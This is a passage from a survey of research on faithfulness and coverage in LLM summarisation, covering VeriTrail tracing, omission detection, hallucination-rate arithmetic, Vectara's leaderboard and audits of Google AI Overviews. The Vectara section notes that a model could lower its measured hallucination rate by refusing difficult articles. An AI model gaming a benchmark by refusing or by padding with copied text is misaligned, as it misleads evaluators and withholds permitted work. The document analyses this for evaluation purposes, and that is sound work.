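The method in the last row had the same average score as merging but didn't improve the ending at all, so an overall score can hide where the errors are. Small differences in this table mean little, because in another of the paper's tables the same model scored up to 0.07 lower in individual fifths on sources of the same length. Merging improved the last fifth by 0.11, which is larger than that difference.

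No one appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2026. The nearest recent result is from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), which found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of generated texts. But that study was about fact-checking without documents, not summarising, so it doesn't show whether current models still lose accuracy towards the end of a long summary.

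### The middle of a long source

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of the source models summarise least faithfully. The researchers used sets of documents, or single papers divided into sections. They scored each summary sentence against every document separately with the MiniCheck checker and kept the highest score. This matches a sentence to the document it is probably about, so a document doesn't score badly just because the summary rarely mentions it.

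On four of six datasets, most models were more faithful to the beginning and end of the source than to the middle. Exceptions included Mixtral, which mainly favoured the beginning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was most faithful to the middle of collections of 100 documents. As the researchers added sections to scientific and medical papers, faithfulness fell and then rose, perhaps because the models began to focus on the end.

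Documents in the middle might be harder to summarise because of their content rather than their position. To test this, Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents to different positions and had GPT-4o summarise each version. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

| Source | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Short scientific texts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
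| Scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Collections of 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The position of important material in the source evidently matters, but its effect varies by dataset. The middle was the worst place on two datasets and the best on two others. The results for the two datasets of papers are harder to interpret, because rearranging a paper's sections also breaks its flow. The clearest effect was in the largest collections, where putting the important documents last raised the score by about 22 points over putting them first.

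The measurements are also rough. On eight sets of human-labelled long summaries, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy averaged only 63.3% when used this way, and GPT-4o with the full source reached 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy as a checker changed by up to 7.8 points when the researchers reordered the documents, so they scored each document separately.

Wan and colleagues found that both merging and incremental updating made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful, whereas Yang and colleagues found that merging helped Llama. The most likely reason is the difference in summary length. Llama's summaries were well over 1,000 words, and merging reduced the errors at the end. Most of GPT-4o's summaries were around 200 words, so they had no long ending to fix, and the extra steps only added chances for error. The models and checkers also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

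### Walking back from the summary to the source

When a staged summary contains an error, comparing it with the source shows that the error exists but not which step introduced it. VeriTrail, the tracing method by Metropolitansky and Larson, uses the intermediate summaries to identify that step.

It represents the process as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, such as a source chunk, a part-summary or the final summary. An arrow from one node to another means the model used the first text to write the second. For the inspection report, arrows run from each chunk to its part-summary, from each part-summary to a merged summary, and from both merged summaries to the final one.

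VeriTrail checks each claim in the final summary by following the arrows backwards:

1. It takes the texts that the model used to write the final summary, and a program gives every sentence in them an identifier.
2. A language model lists the identifiers of sentences that strongly suggest the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any identifier that doesn't exist, so the evidence can't include invented sentences.
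3. The model judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim.
4. If it does, or if the evidence is inconclusive, VeriTrail moves back to the texts behind the nodes that supplied evidence. If it doesn't, VeriTrail moves back to the texts behind all the nodes it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. It repeats this until it reaches the source, runs out of texts to check, or gets *q* "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The user chooses *q*.

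Here is the trail for "Engineers found rust in all six piers", with *q* set to 3:

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both merged summaries | "Engineers found rust in all six piers" (merged summary of parts 3 and 4) | Fully supported |
| 2 | Part-summaries 3 and 4 | "Engineers inspected the six piers and found rust" (part-summary 3) | Not fully supported |
| 3 | Chunks 3 and 4 | "Engineers found rust in two of the bridge's six piers" (chunk 3) | Not fully supported |

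The final verdict is that the source doesn't support the claim. To locate the error, VeriTrail finds the last round with a "fully supported" verdict and identifies the text that supplied the evidence. Here, the round is round 1 and the text is the merged summary of parts 3 and 4, so the error entered when the model merged those parts. If the first *q* verdicts are all "not fully supported", VeriTrail attributes the error to the final step. For a supported claim, the same trail shows how the detail passed from the source to the summary.

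### How well the tracing works

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that keep every intermediate text. The first has 734 claims from new summaries of 22 of the books used by Kim and colleagues, and 14% of them are not fully supported. The second has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles, and 26% of them are not fully supported. The news labels are less certain because agreement among the five annotators was low (alpha = 0.49).

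The table compares VeriTrail with two simpler methods. Retrieval gives the checker the 15 chunks most similar to the claim. The full-text method gives GPT-4.1 Mini the whole book, or as many of the news articles as will fit (about 80%).

| Data | Method | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 84.5 | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Books | VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 74.0 | 86.5% | 44.1% |
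| Books | Retrieval | 69.6 | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| Books | Full text | 60.7 | 17.7% | 68.0% |
| News | VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 79.5 | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| News | VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 76.6 | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| News | Retrieval | 75.1 | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| News | Full text | 62.9 | 29.1% | 60.7% |

At *q* = 3, VeriTrail caught about as many unsupported claims as retrieval did, but scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. Setting *q* to 1 makes it stop at the first "not fully supported" verdict, which catches more errors but flags many more correct claims.

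GPT-4.1 Mini accepted more than four-fifths of the unsupported claims about books, even with the whole book in its prompt. Having the right passage somewhere in the prompt therefore isn't enough to ensure that a model catches unsupported claims. This result doesn't show that full-text checking always fails, because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model and the other methods in the table used GPT-4o.

On books, VeriTrail's verdicts may be better because a language model chooses the evidence, with the graph mainly helping to locate errors. In a test on six of the books, Metropolitansky and Larson kept VeriTrail's backward walk through the graph but chose evidence by similarity search instead of with a language model. This hybrid's best macro F1 was 61.5, below ordinary retrieval (66.6) and the normal *q* = 1 version (69.2). On the news data, the hybrid scored 77.7, between retrieval (72.2) and VeriTrail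 (81.2).

VeriTrail is expensive with a large model. With GPT-4o and *q* = 3, it cost $1.20 per claim for books and $2.12 for news. Retrieval cost $0.12 and $0.04, and human checking cost $1.65 and $2.41. With the cheaper DeepSeek-V3 and *q* = 1, VeriTrail cost $0.06 for books and $0.12 for news.

It also makes mistakes when the evidence is spread thinly. It rejected a correct claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the "interconnected" stories of three women, because the links between them are subtle and scattered through the book. In another case it accepted a claim that Harry was Charlie's husband, though the evidence showed only that she was eager to see him again.

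### Most of the traced errors came from merging

Metropolitansky and Larson used 13 versions of VeriTrail to see where errors in the book summaries began. On average, the versions traced 20% of the errors to the summaries of individual parts, 47% to the first round of merging and 32% to the final merge. These figures come from only about 24 correctly caught errors per version. The versions largely agreed, but nobody checked their results for where errors began against human judgements.

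Part-summaries may contain many errors despite their low figure, because the analysis counts only errors that reached the final text, and most of what a part-summary contains is left out of it. The merges are still the better place to start improving the final summary. A book in this dataset had on average about 67 part-summaries but fewer than three summaries from the first round of merging, so a person could check all the first-round merges by hand.

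## Does grounding cost a long summary detail or coverage?

A summariser can avoid unsupported details by writing very little. The source supports everything in "The council approved a bridge repair", but that sentence covers only one of the bridge article's five facts. Only three of the longer summary's five claims are supported, but it covers three facts: the approval, the cost and the closure.

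| Summary | Claims that the source supports | Source facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| "The council approved a bridge repair" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| The longer bridge summary | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A copy of the whole article | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would prefer the one-line summary to the longer one. The copied article scores perfectly in both columns but is no shorter than the source, so a coverage score is useful only with a limit on length.

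Coverage reverses the calculation behind the share of supported claims. If *F* is the set of important facts in the source and *y* is the summary, then

coverage(*y*) = (1/|*F*|) × Σ 1[*y* entails *f*]

where the sum runs over every fact *f* in *F*. Someone has to choose *F*, and the choice affects the result. If an editor considers the trader's objection unimportant, the longer summary's coverage rises from 3/5 to 3/4.

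The count of three facts is also lenient. S1 gives the date as 4 March, which the summary's "in March" doesn't entail. The summary also leaves out that the closure starts in June, so on a strict reading it covers only the cost.

The summary here lacks specificity. One statement is more specific than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it. "Engineers found rust in two of the six piers" is more specific than "Engineers found rust in some piers", which is more specific than "Engineers found rust". S3 supports all three, so they are equally faithful. Under the annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence is still consistent with the source if it uses broader terms or omits some or all of the details.

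*SAUCE* (2026) scores conversation summaries separately for faithfulness and coverage. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness score but a lower coverage score than Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage score and the lowest faithfulness score.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, included more of the important content and less padding than comparable models without reasoning. But their summaries were no more faithful to the source. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary version.

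### Copying as a way to score well

Some older methods for making summaries more faithful also made them copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested how much of the improvement came from copying. They sorted training examples into four groups by the share of the reference summary's words that came from the source, and trained a version of the language model BART on each group. Annotators then judged the output for 200 articles. (The paper calls the share of copied words "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage of the source's content.)

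The table shows the results for news headlines. Loss Truncation removes training examples that the model predicts poorly, and the DAE method trains only on words that a checker accepts.

| Model | Words taken from the source | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
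| Trained on the most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Both methods beat ordinary training by three to four points. But a straight line between the models for the third and fourth quarters gives about 87.8% and 87.5% at the same levels of copying, so neither method beat training on more extractive examples.

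Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying. Their main results support a weaker conclusion, that the methods helped but no more than a simpler choice of training data would have. Along that line, the extra copying accounts for less than one point, and the model trained on all the data was already well below the line.

Ladhak and colleagues also improved faithfulness without more copying. They had a trained checker look at four candidate headlines and choose the least extractive one it judged faithful. This lowered the share of copied words to 64.6% and kept faithfulness at 84.2%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

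### Source passages as replacement or evidence

Copied text takes up more room than a paraphrase of its main point, which matters more when the source is a book. In staged summarisation, the model normally merges part-summaries without seeing the source again. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested whether giving the model source passages as it merges would help. They ran Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 151 sets of US federal court documents and 194 books published after 2022. Each set or book was at least 100,000 tokens long.

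They chose passages in three ways:

- **Extracted:** a trained program picks up to 20 important sentences.
- **Retrieved:** a keyword search finds the passages that best match the part-summary.
- **Cited:** the model cites passages as it writes the part-summary, and a program keeps the ones it cited most.

The passages then either replaced the part-summaries, so the model wrote the merged summary from source text alone, or were supplied alongside them as evidence. In the second case, the model was instructed to take the gist from the part-summaries and use the passages only for proofreading.

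Ou and Lapata scored each model summary against the source with AlignScore and against an expert's summary with PRISMA. PRISMA splits both summaries into facts. Fact precision is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary entails, and fact recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary entails. The PRISMA score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the scores for books with the 70-billion-parameter model.

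| Method | AlignScore | PRISMA | Fact precision | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.4 | 32.7 |
| Extracted passages as replacement | 59.7 | 23.5 | 45.1 | 15.9 |
| Retrieved passages as replacement | 66.7 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| Cited passages as replacement | 78.4 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 22.1 |
| Extracted passages as evidence | 58.5 | 45.6 | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Retrieved passages as evidence | 59.3 | 44.3 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
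| Cited passages as evidence | 57.0 | 40.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

Replacing the part-summaries with cited passages raised AlignScore by more than 20 points but cut PRISMA by almost half. Ou and Lapata read the resulting summaries and found that many dwelt on minor details, such as casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A passage from a novel may take 100 words to describe an event that a part-summary would cover in a sentence, which leaves less room for other events.

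Raising the limit on merged text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens helped only a little. With the smaller model and retrieved passages used as replacement, it increased PRISMA for books from 23.3 to 27.9. Using the same passages as evidence gave 38.4 with the original limit.

Using extracted passages as evidence gave the best PRISMA score because it improved recall. Fact recall was five points higher than with plain merging, while fact precision was about two points lower. The passages seem to have helped the model include more of what the experts considered important, even though the prompt told it to use them only for proofreading.

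The pattern was similar but weaker for court documents. Using cited passages as replacement raised AlignScore from 76.3 to 85.8 but lowered PRISMA from 48.2 to 40.6. Using extracted passages as evidence raised PRISMA to 49.7.

### Why the two scores disagree

AlignScore measures whether the source supports the summary, so a list of accurate but trivial details can score well. PRISMA penalises any detail missing from an expert's summary, even if it is correct. If the expert's summary of the bridge article didn't mention the trader, "A trader objected" would lower a model's fact precision. The fact precision of 21.5 for cited passages as replacement therefore doesn't mean nearly four-fifths of the facts were false.

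Ou and Lapata manually checked summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, to see which score was more reliable. The table gives results for three of the five methods they checked, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Claims | Correct | Contradicted | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted passages as evidence | 33 | 24 (72.7%) | 6 | 3 |
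| Plain merging | 44 | 26 (59.1%) | 12 | 6 |
| Extracted passages as replacement | 43 | 21 (48.8%) | 10 | 12 |

This ranking matches PRISMA's. AlignScore put extracted passages as replacement slightly above the other two methods.

The worst of the three summaries shows how a model can go wrong when it works only from real passages. The novel is about a romance between Nash Morgan, a police chief, and Lina Solavita, an insurance investigator whom criminals kidnap. The summary leaves out the romance and the kidnapping. It says that Nash "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", which was probably a joke in the original, and later describes Nash and the villain as threats that the community and a security team are dealing with.

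One book can't show much about the methods in general. With so few claims, the 14-point gap between the summary written with evidence and the one from plain merging could easily be chance. Plain merging also produced two more correct claims, so the summary written with evidence was more accurate but not more detailed. Ou and Lapata didn't hand-check a summary that used cited passages as replacement, so the check can't show whether the AlignScore of 78.4 reflects a real gain in faithfulness.

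### Finding omissions without an expert's summary

PRISMA needs an expert's summary, which rarely exists for a new document. Omissions are harder to find than unsupported details because an omission leaves no text in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*.

Omissions can also be more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% of the summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

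OmitEHR looks for omissions by learning what clinicians usually include. It has three steps:

1. A small model scores every sentence in a patient's notes for how likely a clinician would be to include its content in a summary. It learned this from 5,000 hospital stays with summaries written by clinicians.
2. A program keeps the *K* highest-scoring sentences. Lin and colleagues set *K* to 100.
3. A language model checks whether the AI-generated summary covers each of these sentences, and the program lists those it doesn't cover.

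In symbols, for a source *S* and a summary *y*:

possible omissions = Top*K*(*S*) ∩ {*s* : *y* does not cover *s*}

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. Checking a summary cost 3 to 13 cents.

The average of 5.6 omissions is far higher than the review's 46 in 147 summaries, or about one for every three summaries. The summaries came from different systems, but the method of finding omissions probably matters too, since confirming a suggested omission is easier than noticing one unaided. The test also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians reviewed only sentences that one of the two systems had suggested. If clinicians habitually leave something out of their summaries, the model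 will learn to treat it as unimportant.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test for one chosen fact at a time by changing it in the source. If a summary includes the fact, the change should make that summary less likely, much as removing a passage does in ContextCite. For a summary *y*, a source *C* and an altered source *C*′, they compute

Δ = ℓ(*y* | *C*) − ℓ(*y* | *C*′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. Suppose someone changes the cost of the bridge repair to £3.7 million. Δ should be large for a summary that gives the cost as £2.4 million, and close to zero for one that doesn't give the cost.

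They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a fact that the other omitted. They measured AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random summary with the omission as more suspect than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). With up to three altered versions of each source, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 across four open models. The best of the other methods, an entailment model, scored 0.64.

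However, the method is also sensitive to wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used a single altered version and subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the fact, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone also has to choose which facts to test, so the method can't detect omissions that nobody thought of.

### Does asking for citations change what a model includes?

Ou and Lapata also ran plain merging with one change: they asked the model to cite its input after every sentence. This is a fairly direct test of how citations affect a summary's content.

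| Source and model | Fact recall, without → with citations | Fact precision | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 8B | 27.3 → 28.9 | 61.5 → 45.6 | 55.8 → 59.1 |
| Books, 70B | 32.7 → 31.7 | 59.4 → 49.9 | 57.8 → 59.2 |
| Court documents, 8B | 38.8 → 36.8 | 55.1 → 51.7 | 72.9 → 82.0 |
| Court documents, 70B | 41.5 → 41.6 | 57.5 → 54.9 | 76.3 → 82.7 |

Asking for citations changed fact recall by at most two points, with no consistent direction. AlignScore rose in all four comparisons, and fact precision fell in all four. This may be because a model that must cite a passage prefers details that one passage states outright, and experts leave many of those out. Kim and colleagues' readers had difficulty citing evidence for claims about a novel's style, which would fit this explanation. But Ou and Lapata didn't test it, and the models are old.

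Training a model to cite may have a different effect from asking it to cite. In *C²-Cite* (2026), a model trained on answers with citations answered less correctly than one trained on answers without them. The paper suggests that citation markers disrupt writing patterns the model had already learned, and it proposes a training method to avoid this.

A system can also lose content by leaving out anything it can't cite, as the stricter methods did in the question-answering study by Yeginbergen and colleagues. Prompting alone scored higher on yes/no questions, partly because it let the model answer without citing anything. Yeginbergen and colleagues don't count this as better performance, since their task required evidence. But a reader who only wanted the answer would have been worse off with the stricter methods.

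### Selecting passages and deleting claims

Giving a model source passages as evidence can add content to its summary, but limiting it to selected passages tends to remove content. For example, the summariser that Chu and colleagues built for medical abstracts left out more when it had only the selected sentences than when it also had the full abstract. Its claim precision was 68.4% without the abstract and 67.2% with it, so the extra content barely reduced accuracy.

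Selecting sentences first can also make a summary short and incomplete. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), GPT-4.1 extracted important sentences and then used them to help write a summary. People rated these summaries and ordinary summaries written by GPT-5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
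| GPT-4.1, extract then write | 2.77 | 3.98 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 4.48 | 4.42 | 3.17 |

In one example, the source explained how to cut vegetables into thin sticks, and the extract-then-write summary left out the final cut. Some of the gap in the ratings may be due to GPT-5 being a newer model, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of extraction.

Deleting claims from a finished summary needn't reduce coverage. If an editor deletes the two bad claims from the bridge summary, its faithfulness rises from 60% to 100% and it still covers three facts. Correcting "all six piers" to "two of the six piers" would be better than deleting it, since the summary would then cover four facts. Coverage falls when a checker wrongly flags a correct claim and the system deletes it.

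*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured what short research briefs written by a small model lose through such repairs. Recall here is the share of relevant papers that the brief cites, and the last column is recall multiplied by faithfulness.

| Version | Faithfulness | Recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Gate | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Revise | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
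| Reattribute | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |

All three repairs worked by dropping weak claims or giving them new citations. They made the briefs much more faithful but cut recall by 22% to 31%. The product of faithfulness and recall rose slightly each time, though the paper concludes that none of the repairs beat the first draft on this measure. Raising the selection threshold in Guan's CAMS has a similar trade-off.

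### Length and accuracy

A longer text can hold more detail, but it can also be less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people from memory at five lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct facts as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many errors.

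Accuracy seems to fall mainly because the model runs out of things it knows well. When Zhao and colleagues put an error in a biography's first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, the later sentences were no less accurate overall. Putting more text before a new passage didn't make that passage less accurate either. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

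Running out of source material should matter less when a model summarizes a book, because a long source gives it plenty to write about. It would matter if someone asked for 500 words about the five-sentence bridge article, because the model would have to repeat itself or add details from elsewhere. It doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues found less support near the end of Llama's summaries, since those sources still had unused material.

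Limiting summary length made some models more faithful in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026). Llama-70B's rate of unfaithfulness fell from 9.0% to 5.6%, but Jais-70B's rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. The paper notes that a shorter summary has fewer places for an error to occur. It didn't directly test whether the shorter summaries were less useful.

A short summary of a long source doesn't necessarily cover less than a longer one by another model. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) compared the length of several models' summaries of book-length texts with their recall of key facts, and found almost no correlation (−0.07 overall). Some models used many more words than others without including more of the key facts. The comparison mixed different models, so it doesn't show that a user could halve one model's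 word limit without losing key facts.

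## How often do current systems write unsupported details?

Recent measurements include rates as low as 3.3% and as high as 43.3%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The bridge summary, for example, has an error rate of 40% when counted by claim, 33% by sentence and 100% by whole summary.

### Converting one rate into another

Suppose a share *p* of all claims is unsupported, each summary has *n* claims, and errors are independent. The chance that a summary contains at least one unsupported claim is

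1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per claim and 30 claims, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| Unsupported claims | Summaries of 10 claims with an error | Of 30 claims | Of 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 11% | 69% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Error rates per sentence fall between the rates per claim and per summary. If each sentence has three claims, an error rate of 2% per claim means that about 6% of sentences contain an error. The formula can also convert a rate per summary into a rate per claim. If 10% of ten-claim summaries contain an error, about 1% of the claims are unsupported.

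Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads a passage may write several wrong claims about it. At an error rate of 2% per claim, summaries with 30 claims average 0.6 errors each. If every error fell in a different summary, 60% of summaries would contain one. If the errors were concentrated in as few summaries as possible, 2% of summaries would have every claim wrong and the rest would have no errors. A 2% error rate per claim could therefore mean that anywhere from 2% to 60% of summaries contain an error.

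In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the generated answers that appear above Google's search results. Each Overview made about 13 claims on average, and the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of all claims. If the errors were independent and every Overview had the same length, about 22% of Overviews would have no unsupported claims. The actual share was 41.9%. Differences in length explain some of the gap, since an Overview with only three claims often has no unsupported ones. But the errors were also concentrated in certain Overviews. In 205 of the 7,491 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did.

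A published rate also includes the checker's own mistakes. If a checker catches a share *s* of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the supported ones, it reports a rate of

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The checker in the earlier example caught 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so it would report a rate of 13.5% when the true rate was 5%. Researchers who know *s* and *f* can recover the true rate:

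*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

The estimated share of unsupported claims is sensitive to small errors in *f*. Assuming that the checker wrongly flags 8% of supported claims instead of 10% would raise the estimate from 5% to 7.6%.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The software company Vectara has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported details. In November 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles that models summarized with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover ten fields, such as law, medicine and sport, and include a personal essay about panic attacks and a reference manual for an electronic device. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex.

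Each model receives an article and a prompt to summarise it using only the passage, without inferring anything, in no more than 20% of the original length. If the model can't summarise the text, it should reply with a set sentence saying so. Vectara's checker, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

Refusals don't count towards this rate, so a model could improve its score by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a model refuses 5% of the articles and fails on 10% of the rest. If it had summarized the refused articles too and failed on all of them, its rate would have been 14.5%. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate, and its launch ranking included only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

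Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fast Google model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

Summaries of long articles may fail more often because they can be longer. Under the 20% limit, a 500-word article allows a 100-word summary and a 5,000-word article allows a 1,000-word summary. A longer summary contains more claims, so it is more likely to include a mistake even if the model's error rate per claim stays the same.

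Summary length could also affect the ranking of models, but probably not enough to explain the results. By the formula above, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need more than four times as many claims as Flash Lite's to account for the whole gap between 3.3% and 13.6%, which seems unlikely when the prompt asks both models to be concise. Reasoning models might also score worse because they draw more conclusions of their own, despite the instruction not to infer. A checker might reject "Engineers found rust in a third of the piers" even though the arithmetic is right.

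A score for a whole summary can also miss a single wrong detail in otherwise accurate text, so at a rate of 13.6%, some of the other 86.4% of summaries may still contain errors.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of the announcement. It also keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but prevents outsiders from repeating the scoring with a different checker. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because every model was tested on the same articles with the same checker. The ranking could still be wrong if HHEM scores some writing styles more strictly than others.

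### FACTS Grounding

Vectara's hallucination rate doesn't penalise vagueness, but FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, disqualifies unhelpful responses. Each of the benchmark's 1,719 examples pairs a document with a request that the model must answer using only that document. A panel of language models judges each response as a whole.

Google DeepMind (2024) tested nine models when it launched the public ranking, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%. Responses could lose credit for being unhelpful as well as for being ungrounded, so the remaining 16.4% is not a hallucination rate. It also can't be compared with Vectara's 3.3%, because the models, documents, requests and judges were all different.

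That score is now two years old. *The FACTS Leaderboard* of 2025 kept the prompts but changed the judges, so a model's score could differ between the two versions even if its answers stayed the same. The newer leaderboard also includes other tests of factuality, so a model's overall score is not a measure of grounding.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Benchmarks use requests that researchers chose. To study what people see in practice, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews it returned. More than a third of the Overviews were about sport. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split each Overview into claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the Overview cited.

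| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for 2025 |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but the cited pages disagree about the year |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
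| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Details absent from the source were 2.6 times as common as contradicted ones. Absent details were also more common in older studies of summaries.

The "vague" label is lenient. A careful reader wouldn't accept that the 2026 ceremony will end at 10:30 just because the 2025 one did. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%, although some of them may be acceptable.

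Other features of the method raise the rate. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video could look unsupported. Of the claims they labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 were in Overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very favourable, because a claim that contradicts another cited page would still contradict it even if a video supported the claim.

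Live information caused a similar problem. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of those searches were for weather forecasts. The forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, so false alarms seem rare, at least given the pages that Grok could read. But they checked only 40 of the claims that Grok had passed, too few to show how many errors it missed. For every 1% of passed claims that were actually unsupported, the overall rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. In a separate check of 100 Overviews, about a sixth of the facts were missing from Grok's list of claims, so Grok never judged them.

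A later audit produced a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, on 16–18 September 2026. They used HallOumi, a small open checker, to compare 12,175 statements from the Overviews with the cited pages. After correcting for the checker's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages did not support 43.3% of the statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

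The subject doesn't explain why this rate is four times as high. Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims in the audit by Xu and colleagues, at 5.2%, though the category had just 74 Overviews.

A more likely reason is that the two teams tested different things. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. Suppose an Overview about the bridge gives the correct cost but cites the wrong article for it, and cites the right article elsewhere. The claim would pass Xu and colleagues' audit but fail Agnoli and colleagues'. The lower rate is more relevant to whether Google's system invents details, and the higher rate to whether a reader who follows a link will find the statement there.

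The searches also differed in length. The health questions averaged 44 words, and some were whole conversations. Most of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected came from searches of four words or fewer. Such short searches may be easier to answer from a single page.

The checker may also account for some of the gap. HallOumi agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that people accepted. The correction is meant to remove this bias, but an estimate based on 100 statements is rough.

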